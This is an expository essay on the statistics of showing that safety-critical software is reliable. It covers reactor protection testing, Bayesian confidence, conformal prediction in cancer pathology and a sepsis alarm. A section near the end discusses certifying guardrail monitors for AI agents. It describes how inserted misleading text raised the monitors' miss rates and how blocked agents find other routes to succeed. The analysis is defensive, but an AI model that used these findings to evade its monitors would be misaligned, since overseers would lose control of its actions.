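Protecting against smaller errors takes fewer extra tests. If a plant has 50 very rare kinds of accident, giving each at least five tests adds no more than 250 to the 4,600 that the Sizewell B target requires. Without the extra tests, the bound could be a hundred times worse if the testers estimate that a kind of accident makes up one demand in a million when it might make up one in 10,000.

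None of this helps with an accident missing from the list, because the tests don't cover it and the formulas leave out its share of real demands. Engineers make such lists by thinking about what might break, so confidence that a list is complete depends on confidence in their judgment.

### Errors of judgement and correlated demands

In software testing, the oracle is whatever decides whether a test passed or failed. That decision was easy at Sizewell B, but even there a correct response means shutting the reactor down safely and keeping it safe, not just producing a trip signal. An oracle that always misses one type of failure is worse than one that misses failures at random, because more tests will never expose the fault. Testers sometimes compare a program's outputs with those of a second version that another team wrote from the same specification. If the specification is wrong, both versions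 can make the same mistake, and the test will pass.

Oracles can also raise false alarms. If an oracle wrongly rejected 1 correct response in 1,000, a perfect program would have only a 1% chance of getting through 4,603 demands without a reported failure. The team would reasonably investigate each reported failure and dismiss the false ones, but nobody would have the same motive to recheck the passes, so the only errors left could be those that favour the system.

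The calculation also requires the demands to be independent. There is good physical reason to believe this of a protection system, because real demands are rare and far apart, and the system resets after each trip, so it always starts from the same state. The testers also reset the system between runs, which let them run thousands of demands in a reasonable time. This shortcut is valid only if the length of the wait before a demand makes no difference.

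If the independence fails, it can fail badly. Salako and Zhao describe it with a model in which x is the overall failure probability and λ is the probability that a failure follows a failure. The chance of n clean demands is then

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))^(n−1).

When λ equals x, the demands are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − x)^n. If x is 1 in 1,000 and λ is 0.9, failures arrive in bursts of ten on average, and the chance of 4,603 clean demands rises from 1% under independence to 63%. The long-run failure rate is still the one the test was meant to rule out, but the failures come in rare bursts that the test usually misses. When λ equals 1, a system that succeeds once never fails afterwards, so the chance stays at 99.9% however long the test lasts.

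British practice still relies on these conditions. IEC 61508, the international standard for this kind of safety equipment, calls for tests distributed like real demands, independent runs and an adequate way of detecting failures. In slides for the operator, EDF Energy, Kuball (2024) presents statistical testing as one of several ways to build independent confidence in a system, alongside checks on how the manufacturer produced it.

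### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* compares the Sizewell B requirement with one for aircraft flight control, where the permitted failure rate may be 1 in a billion per flight hour. Testing for such a rate requires billions of failure-free flight hours, and 4.6 billion hours is about 525,000 years, or 525 years with a thousand copies running side by side.

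In 1993 two pairs of researchers argued that no cleverer use of tests avoids the problem. One pair, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, made their case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The failure rates of two redundant programs can be multiplied only if the programs fail independently. If they do, and each fails on 1 demand in 10,000, both fail together on 1 in 100 million, and a few tens of thousands of tests on each would seem to be enough. But programmers who work separately on the same problem tend to make mistakes at the same difficult points. Butler and Finelli concluded that checking independence to the required precision takes about as much testing as measuring the combined failure rate directly.

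Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached it through belief. Take an assessor who starts with no opinion, so that every failure probability from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. After n clean demands, the assessor's probability that the next m will also be clean is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

When m is about equal to n, this probability is about one half. Guidance from the Safety and Reliability Society likewise gives software that has run for a time t without failure a 50:50 chance of running for another t without failure. For a 99% chance of getting through a given period without failure, the software needs a failure-free record about 99 times as long. After 4,602 demands without failure, a protection system would have a 99% chance of handling the next 46 without failure, which at one demand a year would cover the lifetime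 of most reactors. By the same reasoning, a fleet of aircraft that will fly tens of millions of hours would need billions of hours of failure-free testing.

An assessor with stronger initial beliefs can reach a stronger conclusion, but most of its strength then comes from those beliefs. Anyone who is confident of a failure rate of 1 in a billion after a feasible test was nearly that confident beforehand, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to justify such confidence from the quality of the development or the record of earlier programs. Flight-control software may still be that reliable, since their argument concerns only what anyone can show before the aircraft enters service.

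An official British study group chaired by Littlewood agreed in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) that the reliability anyone can demonstrate for software is "quite modest", and that safety cases should not require more. It also called claims of extreme reliability "not believable" when they rest on the complete independence of two software systems. Sizewell B's secondary system has no software, which makes shared failures less likely, but multiplying the two systems' targets to get 1 in 10 million would still require an argument that they fail independently.

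### Starting from a partial belief

Most assessors have only a partial opinion about a system's failure rate. A Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible value of that rate, but an engineer may be able to say only "I am 95% sure that it is no worse than 1 in 10,000". If software fills in the rest with a convenient curve, part of the answer comes from the curve. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, published in 2011 by Bishop, Bloomfield and three colleagues, introduced a different approach, now called conservative Bayesian inference. It takes the most pessimistic result across every prior distribution that fits the stated belief.

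Before any test, the worst prior consistent with the engineer's statement puts 95% of the probability at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 5% on a system that always fails. The expected failure probability, which is also the chance of failing on the next demand, is

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.05.

The remaining 5% doubt accounts for nearly all of the expected failure rate. Demands handled without failure then quickly rule out the worst possibilities. A system that always fails would have failed on the first demand, so the most pessimistic prior has to move its 5% to a failure rate low enough to have a fair chance of passing the test.

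| Clean demands | Worst place for the doubtful 5% | Worst-case expected failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | fails every time | 5 in 100 |
| 10 | about 9 in 100 | 1.9 in 1,000 |
| 100 | about 1 in 100 | 2.9 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | about 1.1 in 1,000 | 1.2 in 10,000 |

A thousand demands are far too few on their own to show a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, but combined with the engineer's belief they bring the worst case to within a fifth of that figure. They cannot bring it any lower than 1 in 10,000, because the belief always allows the failure rate to be exactly that. The method uses the test to check a belief, so the quality of the result depends on the basis for the engineer's 95% confidence. If the engineer can't defend that number, being conservative about the rest doesn't help.

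*Conservative bounds for the pfd* applies similar reasoning to a pair of programs that different teams developed to back each other up. It starts from a pessimistic failure probability for the pair and updates it after the pair handles demands without failing.

### When more clean tests lower confidence

The analysis so far assumes that the demands are independent. Salako and Zhao examined what happens when the assessor has some doubt about this. In their main example, the assessor gives a 5% probability to positive correlation and 5% to negative correlation, and they again use the worst prior consistent with these beliefs. As failure-free demands accumulate, confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000 at first rises much as it does under independence, then peaks and falls towards zero. They prove that this happens whenever the assessor gives positive correlation any probability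 above zero. Doubt about negative correlation has almost no effect.

A simplified example with three possibilities shows the mechanism. The assessor is 75% sure that the software fails independently on 1 demand in 100,000, and gives a 20% probability to independent failures at a rate just above the limit of 1 in 10,000. In the remaining 5% case, the probability of failure on each demand is the same as in the second case, but either every demand fails or none does, so if the first demand succeeds, the whole test does.

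| Clean demands | Confidence if the last 5% also assumes independence | Confidence with the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 30,000 | 98% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Even good software that fails once in 100,000 demands should fail about ten times in a million. If a test of a million demands records no failures, the best remaining explanation is that the test cannot reveal them. Salako and Zhao give two ordinary causes: the demands may be unrepresentatively easy, or the oracle may miss failures. Their correlation parameter represents these faults as well as demands that actually influence one another.

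*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines software simple enough that it might contain no faults at all, which can be a reasonable hope for a reactor's protection system. If the assessor believes the software may be perfect, confidence no longer collapses, since perfect software would also never fail. Confidence levels off at 93% for an assessor who is 70% sure of perfection and gives 5% probability to positive correlation, because no number of failure-free demands can distinguish perfect software from a test that always passes. Salako and Zhao also found cases in which an assessor is more confident after a few failures than after none, because an isolated failure followed by successes shows that the test can detect a failure and that outcomes are not all alike.

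The worst prior is extreme, and it is fair to object that no engineer believes all outcomes are exactly alike. Salako and Zhao offer the calculation as a sensitivity check. If the cautious figure stays close to the ordinary one for the planned number of demands, the independence assumption does little harm. In the small example the gap is 3 points at 10,000 demands, about twice the number run at Sizewell B, and 15 points at 100,000, so longer tests need better evidence of independence.

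### The arithmetic of doubt

Suppose an assessor is confident to degree 1 − x that a system's failure probability is at most y. If the assessor is right, the system fails with probability y at worst. If not, the only safe assumption is that it always fails. The overall probability of failure can therefore be as high as

x + (1 − x)y = x + y − xy.

With x at 1% and y at 1 in 1,000, the total is 1.1%, eleven times the claimed bound. Tightening y to 1 in a million lowers it only to 1.0001%. Littlewood and Wright warn that people reading the Sizewell figures are tempted to treat 99% confidence as near certainty and use 1 in 1,000 as the failure probability, when the analysis puts no limit on what the remaining 1% contributes.

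The formula is much too pessimistic for some doubts. The 1% doubt left after a clean test comes from chance in which demands were sampled, and the test shows that the system doesn't always fail. An assessor who began with no opinion would expect a failure probability of only about 2.2 in 10,000 after 4,602 clean demands. But the test can't reduce doubt about the profile, the oracle or independence, because its results would look the same if any of them were wrong. A 1% chance that the profile is badly wrong stays at 1% after 5,000 demands or 5 million.

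The formula also shows a remedy, which is to lower the probability of failure when the assumption is false. If z is that probability, the total is xz + (1 − x)y. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, a bad profile raises the bound to 4%, so a 1% chance of such a profile adds 4 in 10,000 to the total. That is 40% of a target of 1 in 1,000, but 400 times a target of 1 in a million. The extra tests for rare classes reduce z but don't change x.

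Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made the same point about catastrophes in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). For a disaster X and an argument A that X is unlikely, they write

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

"Probing the Improbable" takes as its main case the Large Hadron Collider, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. A physicist's estimate that the chance of this is less than one in a billion is an estimate of P(X | A), the probability of the disaster X if the argument A behind the estimate is sound. Scientific arguments of that kind are certainly wrong more than once in a billion times, so the estimate is a poor guide to P(X) until someone also considers P(X | not A). That term may be tiny, since a flaw in a proof that the collider is safe does not make the collider dangerous, and the paper did not claim that it was. This is less reassuring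 for protection software, because if an argument that the code has no faults is wrong, a fault is quite likely.

Another way to reduce x is to add a second argument. British nuclear practice requires one argument that the developers worked to a high standard and another from independent checks such as statistical testing. If each had a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, both would be wrong 1 time in 10,000. But two arguments, like two programs, can rely on the same mistaken specification or omit the same accident, and then the second reduces x much less than this calculation suggests.

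### Confidence in frontier AI safety cases

Developers of the most capable AI models have also begun to write safety cases, and they face the same question of how much confidence to attach to their claims. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Stephen Barrett and colleagues (2025) tried to put a probability on the top claim of a case about misuse of a model for cyberattacks. Such claims are usually stated without qualification, for instance that deploying the system poses no unacceptable risk, but the evidence seldom justifies that certainty.

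They used Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby developed for critical systems in general. Assessors first check whether the argument is sound. They search for defeaters, meaning reasons why a step might be false, and must answer each one or record it as a remaining doubt with a judgement of how much it matters. They then assign probabilities. A cautious way to combine these is to add up the doubts. If a conclusion needs four claims and an assessor is 99% sure of each, the doubt about the conclusion is at most 4%, however the claims depend on one another. For Sizewell B, the four claims might concern the profile, the oracle, the independence of the runs and whether the tested program is the installed one, and a doubt of 4% would be forty times the target.

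Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to produce the individual numbers. They proposed replacing the experts with language models in a version of the Delphi method, in which participants estimate separately, see one another's reasons and revise. This makes the estimates easier to repeat and inspect, but it is less clear that it makes them more accurate. Models trained on much the same text may share errors, in which case their agreement is weak evidence. They also reported that attempting the estimates improved the safety case by showing which steps needed more work, a benefit that does not depend on the final number being right.

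Two objections to such numbers seem to me hard to answer. The first was already in the older engineering literature. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, of NASA, reviewed the proposed techniques in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017) and found that they can give implausible results. Proponents had mostly supported the techniques with an example that gave a sensible answer, rather than with an experiment. The second objection is that adding up the doubts about each claim gives a more candid argument a worse score. A team that spells out 100 claims at 99% each ends with no guaranteed confidence, while a team that folds the same argument into four claims at 99% each reports 96%.

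The idea of an operational profile also fits misuse poorly, because the demands depend on the system's weaknesses. Reactor accidents are not chosen to exploit gaps in the software, but people who want a model's help with a cyberattack try one request after another until something works. A failure rate measured on requests that somebody else wrote may therefore be far below the rate they achieve, and z can be close to 1 for the users of most concern.

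## Conformal prediction in cancer diagnosis from tissue images

Software that reads tissue samples faces an easier problem than a model whose users look for its weaknesses, because tumours do not adapt to the software. If next month's patients resemble last year's, a hospital can use stored samples with known diagnoses to estimate how often the software will be wrong. Conformal prediction uses these samples to return a set of possible diagnoses instead of one, and guarantees that the set contains the right diagnosis with at least a probability the hospital chooses beforehand.

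Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, applied conformal prediction to prostate biopsies, thin cores of tissue that a pathologist examines for cancer under a microscope. The cores came from a screening trial of men aged 50 to 69 in Stockholm. The team trained neural networks on 6,951 cores from 1,069 men and set aside 837 cores from another 123 men for the conformal step. They tested the system on 794 cores from 123 further men, all from the same laboratory and scanners. An experienced pathologist supplied the reference diagnoses.

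| Result on 794 cores | Software alone | With conformal prediction at a stated 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct single diagnosis | 780 (98%) | 618 (78%) |
| Wrong diagnosis | 14 (2%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Both "benign" and "cancer", so a pathologist decides | none | 175 (22%) |

Ten of the 14 errors were missed cancers, as was the one that remained. The gain came from identifying 175 cores on which the software should not decide alone, not from better networks. A pathologist still had to read those cores.

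### From stored cases to a threshold

Let 1 − α be the coverage the hospital wants, meaning the probability that the set contains the true diagnosis. The simplest version of the method has four steps:

1. Train the model, freeze it, and take n cases with known diagnoses that it has never seen. These are the calibration cases.
2. Score each case by how badly the true label fits, for example 1 minus the probability that the model gives to that label.
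3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new case, score every possible label and return all those at or below the threshold.

With nine calibration cases and α = 0.1, the rank is 9, so the threshold is the largest score. If that score is 0.70, every label with a probability of at least 30% enters the set. A core with a 90% probability of being benign gets the set {benign}, and one with a 60% probability gets both labels. With α = 0.2, the rank drops to 8. If the eighth score is 0.45, a label needs a probability of at least 55%, so a core with a 52% probability of being benign gets an empty set. An empty set always misses the true label, so a hospital should also send these cores to a pathologist.

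The proof of the guarantee uses only exchangeability. Add the score of the new case's true label to the n calibration scores. The model was already frozen, so it treats all n + 1 cases alike, and since every order of the cases is equally probable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The set contains the true label exactly when the new score is at or below the threshold, which happens when its rank is k or lower. The probability of that is

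k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Rounding up adds less than one rank, so without ties the probability is also less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise the probability. Wilks's bound on reactor temperatures uses the same kind of counting.

A poor model still achieves the coverage, but with larger prediction sets. Olsson and colleagues saw this when they moved from detecting cancer to grading it on a five-point scale. Without conformal prediction, the software gave the wrong grade for 117 of the 354 cancers (33%). At 80% confidence, 69 prediction sets (19.5%) missed the true grade, including 7 empty sets, which was just within the permitted 20%. But only 132 sets (37%) contained only the correct grade.

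Pathologists also disagree about grades. On 87 other cores, the sets at 80% confidence included 83% of the votes of 23 specialists. Grading remains the weak point of such software. In *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (2026), agreement with the reference pathologist in two archived collections was 0.86, where 1 is perfect, but fell to 0.71 and 0.68 when benign cores were excluded.

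### The least error rate a sample can support

The rank k cannot be larger than n, because there is no score beyond the last one. This requires (n + 1)(1− α) ≤ n, or

α ≥ 1 / (n + 1).

Coverage of 95% therefore requires at least 19 calibration cases, 99% requires at least 99, and 99.9% requires at least 999. With fewer, the threshold becomes infinite and every prediction set contains every label, so the coverage guarantee still holds but the sets are useless.

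Olsson and colleagues calibrated benign and cancerous tissue separately, on 471 and 366 cores, both far fewer than 999. By the rule above, all their sets at 99.9% would have contained both labels. But they describe a slightly different rule, which excludes a label if no more than 0.1% of the calibration cases in that class have more extreme scores. With 366 cancers, that share is either zero or at least 0.27%, so the software excluded cancer only when a core looked less like cancer than all 366. By the ranking argument, a real cancer does this with probability 1/367, or 0.27%. About one such miss would be expected among the 354 test cancers, and one occurred. This result fits the theory, but the theory supports only 99.7% for cancers, not the stated 99.9%.

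Even 99.7% is optimistic, because the 837 calibration cores came from only 123 men. Cores from one man resemble each other more than they resemble a new patient's, so the cores are not exchangeable, though the men may be. If all of a man's cores had the same score, the chance of a miss for a new patient would be at least 1 in 124. The effect can be small in practice. *Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty* studied multiple sclerosis and calibrated on 5,771 hospital visits by 720 patients. Its observed error stayed close to the stated level throughout.

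### New scanners, new laboratories and rare tissue

Olsson and colleagues scanned 449 slides on two makes of machine. The guarantee held when the training, calibration and test images came from the same machine. When the test images came from the other machine, the error rate was above the permitted rate at every confidence level. The guarantee also failed on 330 slides from another Stockholm hospital and on 1,220 from Stavanger in Norway, where both the laboratory and the scanner differed. A new scanner changes the scores of new cases but not those of the calibration cases, so a new score is no longer equally likely to have any rank among the calibration scores.

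The team then measured how many cases a hospital would need to notice such a problem, by drawing samples of increasing size and testing whether they differed from the calibration data. Detecting the difference took 49 cases for the new scanner, 10 for the second Stockholm laboratory and 12 for Stavanger. A hospital can therefore check for large differences with a few dozen local cases before relying on the software, but subtle ones would take more. If the check fails, the hospital can recalibrate on its own labelled cases. Correcting statistically for a shift in the patients requires knowing how the new patients differ.

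The last test used 179 cores of rare tissue that pathologists find difficult. The software alone misdiagnosed 44 of them (25%). With conformal prediction, it made 3 errors (2%) and flagged 143 cores (80%). The 2% makes the result look better than it was, because it counts flagged cores as successes. The software gave a single answer for only 36 cores, and 3 of those (8%) were wrong. Of the 108 benign samples that mimic cancer, it gave a single answer for two, and both were wrong. Flagging so many cores was the right outcome, but no theorem guaranteed it, since rare tissue is not exchangeable with ordinary tissue.

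Whether prediction sets grow for unfamiliar images depends on the model. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (Hagos, Suutala and colleagues, 2026) applied three conformal methods to three neural networks that classify cells from cervical smears. When noise was added to the smears, the sets grew for only one network. When images of bone marrow were substituted, the sets grew for only one network, a different one. A hospital therefore can't assume that an unfamiliar image will produce a large set.

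### An average over calibration sets

The probability in the guarantee covers two random draws, the new patient and the calibration cases. A hospital normally calibrates once and uses the same threshold for thousands of patients, so the draw of calibration cases affects all of them. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, object that the usual argument requires new calibration cases before each round of use, which they consider infeasible in a clinic.

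For a given calibration set, the actual coverage is the share of all future cases whose true label scores at or below the threshold. If the cases are independent draws from one distribution and the scores have no ties, each calibration score falls at a random percentile of that distribution. The actual coverage is then the k-th smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, which follows the Beta distribution

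Beta(k, n + 1 − k).

With n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, k is 901 and the distribution is Beta(901, 100). Its mean is 90.01% and its standard deviation is just under 1 percentage point. About 95% of calibration sets give an actual coverage between 88% and 92%, and nearly half give slightly less than 90%. Smaller sets do worse:

| Calibration cases | Distribution of actual coverage at a 90% target | Chance that it is below 85% |
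|---|---|---|
| 10 | Beta(10, 1) | 20% |
| 50 | Beta(46, 5) | 11% |
| 200 | Beta(181, 20) | under 2% |
| 1,000 | Beta(901, 100) | under 0.01% |

Kladny and colleagues confirmed this with a network that sorted images of colon tissue into nine types. With 10 calibration cases, coverage fell below 85% in 19% of calibrations. They conclude that a guarantee for a single calibration set is useful only when the set is very large. That seems too pessimistic for common conditions, since 200 cases remove most of the risk of a large shortfall, but a hospital may need many years to collect 200 cases of a rare tumour.

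A hospital can also get a stronger guarantee by choosing a higher rank, though the prediction sets become somewhat larger. With 1,000 calibration cases, using the score at rank 916 instead of 901 gives 95% confidence that the actual coverage is at least 90%. For the prostate study, the same reasoning leads back to the rule of three. Setting the threshold at the most extreme score among the 366 calibration cancers gives 95% confidence that the software misses fewer than about 0.8% of cancers, which is eight times the error rate that the 99.9% label implies.

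### An average over patients

Coverage of 95% is compatible with 50% coverage in a tenth of the patients, if the other nine tenths always get a correct set:

0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are never right for patients under 25 but are right often enough for older patients to compensate. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, a study of skin lesions, describes the method as providing an uncertainty bound for each individual, which it calls useful for personalised healthcare. Each patient does get their own prediction set, but the 95% coverage rate describes the whole stream of patients.

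Patients would prefer a guarantee for people exactly like them, but Vladimir Vovk concluded in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) that exact validity for each object usually cannot be achieved. Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved a similar result in 2014, which Barber and colleagues restate. Suppose a method predicts a number, such as a fall in blood pressure, and has 95% coverage at almost every possible combination of patient characteristics, whatever the distribution. Then its prediction intervals have infinite expected length at almost every combination that no two patients share.

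The reason resembles the one Bahadur and Savage found for averages. If the characteristics include a continuous measurement, no calibration patient matches the new one exactly. Patients with exactly these values could respond completely differently from everyone else, and the calibration data would almost certainly look the same whether or not they did. A method that is valid in both cases therefore has to allow for any response. With a finite list of diagnoses, it would have to include each diagnosis at least 95% of the time, however implausible.

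Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to meet it is to set the overall target at 99.5%, because even if all the misses fell in one tenth of the patients, they would affect only 5% of that group. But this needs at least 199 calibration cases and produces far larger prediction sets, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for estimating the mean or median outcome of patients with given characteristics.

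The demand is impossible because "every" includes arbitrary groups of patients who have nothing in common. The practical remedy is to name the important groups in advance and run the four steps separately in each. If the cases within a group are exchangeable, the ranking proof applies there unchanged. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) reports that Lu and colleagues maintained coverage across demographic groups in this way for software that classifies skin images.

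The groups can also be the diagnoses themselves, as in the prostate study. This works even though a new patient's true diagnosis is unknown, because the software tests "cancer" against the threshold from past cancers and "benign" against the threshold from past benign cases. Without separate thresholds, a program could meet a 95% target in a population where 5% of cores are cancerous by calling every core benign.

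Each group needs at least 19 calibration cases for 95% coverage, and more for a stable threshold. Dividing patients by age, laboratory and tumour type together soon leaves too few cases in some groups. Someone also has to identify the right groups, because patients in an unlisted group have only a guarantee about average coverage across a wider population.

### Correct sets and harmful decisions

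Suppose that a set for a skin lesion contains both melanoma and a harmless mole, and the clinic sends the patient home for a routine check in a year. If the lesion is a melanoma, the patient is harmed even though the set covered the true label. Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, therefore measure error as the share of severe cases that receive a harmful action. Their program penalizes such actions when choosing a set and the treatment that follows from it. They then test the resulting rules on separate calibration data to decide whether to certify each claim.

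On chest X-rays for COVID-19, an earlier method that balances the losses from different decisions recommended no action for 4.68% of the abnormal cases. The penalty reduced this to 0.54% but also increased recommendations for unnecessary care. On a loss scale that included clinicians' views, the average loss rose from 0.39 to 1.18, compared with 2.94 for always choosing the safest action. These were retrospective tests on public image collections, so the rules' effect on patients is not yet known.

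The certificates were harder to obtain than the low error rates. Li and Yu certified a harmful-action rate below 5% for severe cases overall, on both the chest X-rays and the skin images, but could not certify any of their settings at 1%. They gave no certificate for squamous-cell carcinoma, a skin cancer with only 42 calibration cases, although none of the 42 had received a harmful action. With no harmful actions in 42 cases, a single test gives a 95% upper bound of 6.9% on the rate. Because they tested many rules and groups at once, they had to use a stricter confidence level, which raised the bound to 21.6%. At that level, it takes about 200 cases without a harmful action to certify a rate below 5%, and about 1,000 to certify a rate below 1%.

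The prostate software avoids much of this problem because it has only two labels and sends every ambiguous core to a pathologist. With more labels, the effect depends on how doctors use the sets. According to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), there is still no clear account of how sets change people's decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty. A long set may remind a doctor of a possibility or distract from the obvious one.

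Hagos and colleagues examined the contents of the sets as well as their coverage. Their smears came from women at a hospital in rural Kenya. Four experts each labeled 438 test images, with the final labels drawn from four categories. At a 95% target, the conformal sets covered the experts' majority label in 89% to 98% of images, depending on the method and the network. But only about a third of the sets matched the labels the experts had given. Many sets contained labels that no expert had chosen, and others omitted one that an expert had chosen. The experts agreed only moderately with one another, so a perfect match was perhaps too much to expect.

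Some of those sets also fell short of 95% coverage, perhaps partly because the calibration and test images differed. Severe abnormalities made up 3.6% of the calibration images and 8.9% of the test images, which came from 25 slides labelled by a designated group of experts. Coverage tends to be closer to target when the two samples are similar. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) tested several models on cancer data. On the lung-cancer tasks, coverage ranged from 94.7% to 97.8% against a 95% target, and the sets tended to be larger than necessary.

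### Certificates for the actions of AI agents

Developers of AI agents, language models that can send email, move money or edit files, can use a calibrated threshold in a similar way. Many agents run behind a guardrail, a monitor that checks each proposed action and can block it. Often a second model scores how likely the action is to break a rule. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, shows how to set the blocking threshold by a conformal method. The developer collects actions known to break the rule, scores them, and chooses a threshold that lets through no more than a set share of them. The certificate limits the expected share of unsafe episodes, where an episode is one complete task.

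If an episode has several steps, the simplest method divides the permitted risk among them. A limit of 5% over 20 steps leaves 0.25% per step, and calibrating to that level takes at least 399 known violations. Ray notes that calibrating on whole episodes avoids this division, but the developer then needs complete episodes that are exchangeable with future ones.

Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short task descriptions, 35 of them malicious, and at a 5% target error rate every threshold blocked everything. This shows little about the judges, because Ray calibrated on half of the descriptions at a time. Each threshold was therefore based on 17 or 18 malicious descriptions, and even 18 cannot support an error rate below 1/19, or 5.3%. Three more malicious descriptions, enough for 19 in each half, would have made a 5% target possible. At a 10% target, one judge missed about 1% of the malicious descriptions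 but blocked 78% of the harmless ones.

The certificate also requires the violations in the calibration data to be exchangeable with those the agent will propose in use. Ray describes two ways this fails. In one, an attacker adds misleading text to the material the judge reads, without changing the action. In a test with one short insertion and a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. Calibration on ordinary violations therefore does not protect against someone trying to deceive the judge.

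The other problem is that an agent may try something else when a guardrail blocks it. Ray ran 389 tasks with and without a guardrail. The stricter of two guardrails stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 attacks succeeded only when it was in place. The more lenient one stopped 29, but 22 succeeded only when it was in place. An agent's record without a guardrail therefore does not show how safe it will be with one.

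To protect against the attacker, Ray proposes calibrating to a stricter target, lowered by the largest increase in the miss rate that any permitted alteration could cause. This restores the certificate only if someone has verified that maximum increase and it is smaller than the permitted risk per step. Trying out attacks cannot verify it, because the worst attack found gives only a lower bound on the maximum.

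## A hospital sepsis alarm used on patients unlike those it was built on

Olsson and colleagues tested their prostate software on an unfamiliar scanner to measure how much worse it performed. Hundreds of American hospitals also used software in an unfamiliar setting, but without measuring the effect, when they switched on an alarm for sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one in three patients who die in hospital has sepsis. Prompt treatment saves lives, but the early signs are easy to mistake for something else.

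Epic Systems, whose electronic records many of these hospitals use, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model uses a regression formula to turn items in a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100, which it recalculates several times an hour. Epic developed it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The data came from three health care organisations that Epic did not name. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

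Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the alarm at the University of Michigan's hospital, which had not supplied any of Epic's data. They reviewed 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%). The alarm's AUC was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64), so chance variation in which patients were included cannot explain the gap between this result and Epic's figure.

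The hospital's alarm went off at a score of 6. At that setting it flagged 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. Only 843 of the flagged stays, or 12%, involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital does before using the alarm. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would also have missed more than two thirds of the cases. Changing the threshold also can't raise the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds. Epic's stronger point was that the alarm flagged 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients flagged. Whether that justifies the work depends on what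 the hospital would use instead. Epic's director of nursing said in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that, by the company's own analysis, the model flagged 27% fewer patients than an older checklist.

### What counted as sepsis

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, thought the two sides had measured different things, not that Epic had miscalculated. Epic had identified its cases from billing codes, which hospitals assign differently, and had dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The formula therefore learned to predict sepsis that a clinician had already recognised.

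Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, used 77,582 Michigan hospital stays to measure how much the alarm's accuracy depends on when its scores are taken. When they counted every score up to discharge, the AUC was 0.87 and the alarm caught 79% of the septic stays. When they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, the AUC was 0.62 and the alarm caught 38%. When they also excluded scores from after a clinician had ordered a relevant test or treatment, the AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance, and the alarm caught 20%.

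The hospital, the patients and the formula were the same each time. In 85% of the septic stays, clinicians had ordered something for sepsis before the patient met the criteria, and the formula used antibiotic orders as an input. An alarm that goes off after a doctor orders antibiotics is often correct, but the doctor already knows about the sepsis. Statisticians call this label leakage. Leakage may not explain the whole fall to 0.47, because the record also contains fewer laboratory results at that earlier point.

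The choice of sepsis definition matters too, even with the timing settled. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of the alarm on 198,494 encounters at nine Massachusetts hospitals and scored the same output against three official definitions.

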